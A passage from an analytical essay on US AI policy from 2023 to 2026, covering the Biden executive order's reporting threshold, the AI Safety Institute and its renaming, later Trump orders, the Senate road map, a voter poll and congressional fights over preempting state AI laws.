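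There was still a reasonable case for the threshold. A developer can estimate a training run's computation before it starts, but nobody knows in advance what the model will be able to do. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, at least at first. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* argued that the reporting requirement would make it harder for a rogue and very rich company to build an extremely powerful model in secret, and would get developers used to talking with the government as models improved. In *On the Executive Order*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the thresholds reasonable and conservative, and saw the order mainly as a foundation for possible later action.

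On this view, the reporting duty was meant to give early notice of abilities no earlier model had shown, and other laws would have to deal with FraudGPT. This answers the complaint about small models only while the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest ones. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed operation count becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities each year. For this reason, the order required the Commerce Department to keep updating the technical conditions for reporting.

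The reports could also have created a risk that Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama did not discuss. Brookings' *How the White House's AI executive order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* advised the government to assume that attackers would compromise any sensitive information it stored. A file describing how every leading company protects its model weights would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

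### The US AI Safety Institute

The reporting duty would give officials the results of companies' own tests, but the government needed people who could test models to judge those results. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the British AI summit in November 2023, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST. A former staff member recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the main aspiration was to design and run the tests that companies had accepted in voluntary commitments to the White House. Elizabeth Kelly, who came from the White House, became director in February 2024.

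The institute could write guidelines, evaluate models and do research, but it had no authority to demand a model from a company or delay a release. Kaushik's "budget battle" had also gone badly. Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* reported that Congress provided only $10 million to start the institute in fiscal 2024, while cutting NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) supported NIST's request for another $47.7 million. It warned that NIST's buildings were in such poor repair that continued underfunding would force the agency to choose between its employees' safety and its core research.

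In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. Unlike the reporting duty, the agreements let federal staff examine a model directly instead of relying on the developer's account. They were voluntary, so a company that found the tests inconvenient could withdraw, but each had reasons to cooperate, including free expertise on weapons risks and good relations with Washington.

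Digital Future Daily covered the institute that summer in *5 questions for the AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), an interview by Overly, a Politico colleague of Robertson's. Robertson was credited for help with that issue of the newsletter, so the questions aren't evidence of what he thought of the institute.

The institute also had no law formally authorizing it. In August, Kelly pointed to bipartisan progress on a Senate bill that would have done so, the Future of AI Innovation Act, according to Washington AI Network's *U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Elizabeth Kelly on U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024). In December, the institute's future under the new president was still uncertain, as the headline of a Bloomberg Government article by Basu (2024), *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, showed.

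### Revocation, renaming and the return of federal testing

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting duty, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that by the end of that week agencies had already frozen work begun under the order. Trump signed a replacement order that asked for a new AI strategy, and Gastfriend described the replacement as a placeholder. A month later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* later contrasted this remark with what the administration went on to do.

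The institute survived because its existence did not depend on the order. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security. It remained a contact point for companies willing to have their models tested, so voluntary testing continued after the compulsory reporting ended.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, after what CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* called a brief flirtation with licensing. The order created a 30-day window in which companies may voluntarily submit their most advanced models to the government, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). The Brennan Center criticized the order for turning to the Treasury Department for leadership, since Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to run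 a government-wide response to AI. The order gave the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, only a consultative role in developing a classified testing process.

Observers disagreed about where this would lead. CSIS thought the administration had little appetite for regulating the industry. Axios (2026) stressed the lack of formal requirements for developers and thought the policy was about cybersecurity and national security more than AI safety in general. But supporters of tougher rules quoted in POLITICO's *Trump’s AI order is a blow against laissez-faire* (2026) said it could soon lead to mandatory vetting. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute worried about the same thing. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, it praised the rejection of formal licensing but saw hints of a growing federal role in deciding which models count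 as "frontier" and which companies as "trusted partners".

Within ten days, on June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its export control powers, under a different statute, to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, the apparent reason was a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities.

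The directive worked much like a refused license, though only for foreign users. To that extent Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama were right to expect something like licensing, but the directive did not grow out of the reporting duty, which had ended nearly 17 months earlier. Commerce could have used the export controls that already existed in 2023 without Biden's order. The directive also targeted one of the large developers that the two professors had expected licensing to favor. In June 2026 the government feared that a very capable model would help attackers find software flaws, one of the three dangers in the 2023 order's definition. That is some support for having watched the most advanced models closely, although the number of operations in their training was only ever a rough way to identify them.

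Case-by-case decisions of this kind are harder for companies to predict than a fixed reporting rule. Under the 2023 order, a company could multiply three numbers and know whether it had to report, but in 2026 it could follow the voluntary framework and still not know whether Commerce would object to a release.

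## The Senate road map and the House report, 2024

In the fall of 2023, Schumer and three other senators, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds, held nine forums with more than 150 experts. On May 15, 2024, the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page list of priorities better known as the Senate AI road map.

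### What the senators proposed

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's most definite proposal was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense, a figure the group took from an earlier national security commission. It wanted the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency funding for research, chip design, the US AI Safety Institute and overdue repairs to NIST's buildings until the regular budget reached that level.

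On regulation, the senators mostly asked committees to "consider" or "explore" measures. They took the position that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws apply to AI, and asked each committee to look for gaps in its own field. They wrote that an opaque system may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how it reaches its results. They also supported a comprehensive data privacy law and suggested that committees consider banning the use of AI for "social scoring". They did not propose a new AI agency.

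For the most advanced models, the senators favored rules based on what a model can do. Such rules would not go out of date as quickly as the executive order's computation threshold, but they require reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities. Where these did not exist, they suggested "proxy metrics", which could reintroduce a computation threshold.

The Senate road map asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when tests before release should be required, but did not propose a requirement itself. A committee would have had to settle the framework before it could write the rule. The road map also sought similar frameworks for deciding when to put export controls on powerful AI systems and when to classify a system as secret, as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons data. Two years later, the Commerce Department used such export controls on Anthropic's models.

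The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) welcomed the road map and found many of its own positions in it, including funding for a national AI research resource. Civil rights advocates were much less happy. In Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, law professor Spencer Overton complained that the word "bias" appeared only three times, two of them in the appendix. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had made protection from discrimination one of its five principles less than two years earlier.

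### "A plan to have a plan"

A month later, in *Voters like the Senate’s AI ‘road map,’ with an asterisk*, Robertson (2024) wrote that Washington was "fumbling through" possible AI regulations while the technology kept changing "with little oversight". He considered the road map the most sweeping plan available, but "more of a plan to have a plan" than legislation.

That description is fair to the regulatory parts, but less fair to the spending parts, which gave a figure, and to the passages endorsing particular bills. The four senators also could not write laws on behalf of the committees, but Schumer, as majority leader, had more power than any other senator to bring a bill to the floor.

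Most of the issue was about a poll that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had shared exclusively with the newsletter. The institute campaigns for regulation, as Robertson noted. It surveyed nearly 1,500 voters online in early June and reported a margin of error of 5 points. More than half supported the road map and 11 percent opposed it, but over a third were unsure even after hearing what was in it, which was the asterisk in Robertson's headline. He thought voters "might still need a bit more education" about what the proposals would do.

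The institute published further results in AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. Together the two accounts give these levels of support by party:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Training workers for the AI economy | 73% | 41% |
| Federal funding for safety tests of advanced AI | nearly 75% | 38% |
| Rules against AI misinformation | 80% | 59% |
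| Privacy protections when companies use AI | 78% | 65% |
| Monitoring to keep dangerous AI from adversaries | 84% | 72% |
| Government certification before a model's release | 84% | 76% |
| Mandatory security against theft of powerful models | 84% | 84% |

Robertson said Republicans were less enthusiastic because a Democratic leader had introduced the road map under a Democratic president. That probably explains part of the difference, but twice as many Republicans supported government certification of new models as supported federal money for testing them, even though certification is a far heavier intervention. The certification question mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks, while the testing question mentioned federal funding, so the answers may reflect feelings about those things more than settled views on AI policy.

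The margin of error does not cover this kind of problem. For 1,481 people chosen at random, the usual formula gives a margin of about 2.5 points:

0.98 / √1,481 ≈ 0.025

The institute's 5-point margin of error is what a random sample of only about 384 people would give, presumably because the pollsters had to weight their online sample heavily to make it resemble the electorate. The margin for a single party making up a third of the sample would be nearly 9 points. The gap of about 35 points over funding safety tests is too large to be due to chance, but the 12-point gap over keeping AI from adversaries is close to what chance could produce.

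Even when so many respondents do not know a proposal, a poll can show how they react to its stated aims. Few people objected to these, which is useful for a senator to know. But the poll cannot show that voters wanted the road map, or that they would still support it after hearing the cost or an opponent's case. The question about research funding, as Robertson quoted it, did not mention $32 billion. Even a well-informed respondent could not have judged the effects of rules that the senators had only asked committees to consider. Support in a poll also does not mean that anyone will base their vote on the issue. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in describing its own mission that AI mattered less to voters than other topics.

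### Political ads and government purchasing

Two narrower proposals in the same issue were closer to becoming rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates television and radio, had proposed requiring disclosure when election-related ads used AI. Nearly three-quarters of the voters in the poll were worried about misleading AI content in political ads, while 64 percent supported the FCC's rule and another quarter were unsure. As the institute described the rule, broadcasters would be responsible for the disclosure, so it would presumably not cover a deepfake that circulated only on social media.

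The other proposal was a bill by Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, on how the federal government buys and uses AI. Schumer called it "essential" for protecting civil rights and privacy and preventing bias. Robertson wrote that such measures reflected the view that the government should understand its own use of AI before telling anyone else what to do.

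Congress can start more easily with purchasing rules, because the government can set conditions on what it buys without regulating everyone else. A company that wants federal contracts may then test the product it sells to all its customers. A later president could withdraw the White House budget office's guidance on agencies' use of AI, but would need Congress to repeal a law. The Senate road map had also called for testing AI systems during federal procurement.

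### The House task force report

House leaders set up their own task force in February 2024, with 12 members from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Jay Obernolte was its chair and Ted Lieu its co-chair. The task force's report, published on December 17, has 253 pages, 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, according to Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024).

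Obernolte's task force chose to rely on existing regulators rather than a new agency, a question he had raised in 2023. That approach depends on agencies having the staff and money to handle AI. At the press conference, Obernolte said Congress needed to give them tools and resources, but added, "many of these departments have the resources that they need already". Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) pointed out that Congress was preparing a stopgap budget that would keep key technology agencies underfunded.

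Digital Future Daily, though not necessarily Robertson himself, saw no chance that the report would lead to meaningful regulation before that Congress ended, less than three weeks later. The task force was hardly more ambitious. Its members called it "unreasonable" to expect Congress to finish legislating on AI policy that year, in a passage that Fox News quoted in *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence*. Obernolte told NOTUS, for *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, that the report was a beginning and would work only if future Congresses carried out some of its recommendations.

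Much of the newsletter's coverage went to people who wanted lighter regulation but were still disappointed by the report. Adam Thierer liked its "pro-innovation vision", but called it "an abdication of responsibility by Congress" because it did so little about state AI laws. The task force had discussed a moratorium on those laws but recommended only a study. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the newsletter that the task force recognized AI's need for electricity but recommended nothing to speed up power generation. Neil Chilson, who had opposed new AI legislation in 2023, was pleased that the task force looked at particular uses and sectors. The American Civil Liberties Union also approved, calling the report "appropriately cautious" on privacy and civil rights.

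Others criticized the task force in a press release, quoted by Fox News, for its lack of emphasis on "catastrophic risks", and argued that Congress should act decisively after two years of deliberation. Elizabeth Elkind reported for Fox News that the task force also left export controls, election integrity and law enforcement for later work.

### What Congress passed

That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing major AI legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025), which reported at the end of the month that Schumer hoped to revive the effort.

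Young had forecast in 2023 that Congress would very likely pass at least some narrow pieces of an AI regulatory regime by that date. He was too optimistic if a regulatory regime means duties on the companies that make or sell AI. His forecast was right only if it includes defense bill items like the deepfake-detection competition, which does not regulate anyone.

The Take It Down Act, a law like the one he had in mind, came four months late. Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a notice. The road map had supported considering legislation on this problem, so one of its suggestions became law. But the act places no new duty on companies to test the image generators they build.

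It was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills from the Congress that began in 2025. Several other bills had passed one chamber by the end of June 2026. The Senate had approved a bill letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the House had approved a children's online safety package that included disclosure rules for chatbots. A bill by Obernolte and the Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley to protect AI whistleblowers had not passed either chamber, although 69 percent of voters in the 2024 poll had favored making retaliation against them illegal.

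### The dispute over state laws

After 2024, much of Congress's work on AI concerned preemption, its power to override state laws. Thierer had picked this subject, but the road map took no position on it and Robertson did not raise it in his June issue.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation* reported that Texas Republican Ted Cruz, the ban's main backer, was threatening to bring it back. Marsha Blackburn argued that Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* quotes her as saying that Congress had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology".

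Supporters tried to add preemption to the defense bill in December, but Congress refused again. Trump then signed an order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to attach conditions to states' broadband money. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) noted that some Republican governors and some of Trump's own populist supporters thought this approach was too broad. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts to override state laws.

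Supporters of preemption worry that companies will face fifty incompatible sets of rules. State legislators had introduced thousands of AI bills, but some of the most important ones were becoming more alike. According to Axios, New York's governor had rewritten a bill on the most powerful models to closely match a California law. By March 2026, legislators from seven states were comparing bill language in a private group chat, and AI companies were "increasingly comfortable" with the state laws (Axios' *AI+ Government*, 2026). The same newsletter reported that the White House had just sent Congress a framework combining preemption with child safety and other measures. The House and Senate were still far apart on child safety.

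The most detailed federal proposal came on June 4, 2026, from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Its main provisions were:

- a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, which GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described
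- audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)
- a permanent basis in law for existing federal AI programs, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported

The audits went well beyond the road map, and Robertson's phrase would not fit a 269-page draft that imposed duties on named developers. But Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan had helped write it. Unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

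Robertson wrote in June 2024 that what lawmakers put together would depend partly on what they thought would please their constituents. Public opinion has been a poor guide to what Congress would pass, and presidents can ignore it too. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), only 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported negligible differences between the parties and found that preemption was the least popular proposal it tested. In another of the institute's polls, which Digital Future Daily published in *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), only 43 percent of Republicans favored repealing Biden's order, and Trump revoked it six months later. Opinion may have mattered more in blocking preemption, because senators could vote against an unpopular measure.

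Neither party had agreed on what to pass instead, and in that respect "a plan to have a plan" described Congress in 2026 as well as it had described the road map. Republicans were divided over the states, and Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) said the Democrats had only one-off proposals. When asked what his party would do differently if it controlled Congress, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said it would hold hearings.

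Pressure to act grew in September 2026. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate, though perhaps not quickly. By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs of AI.
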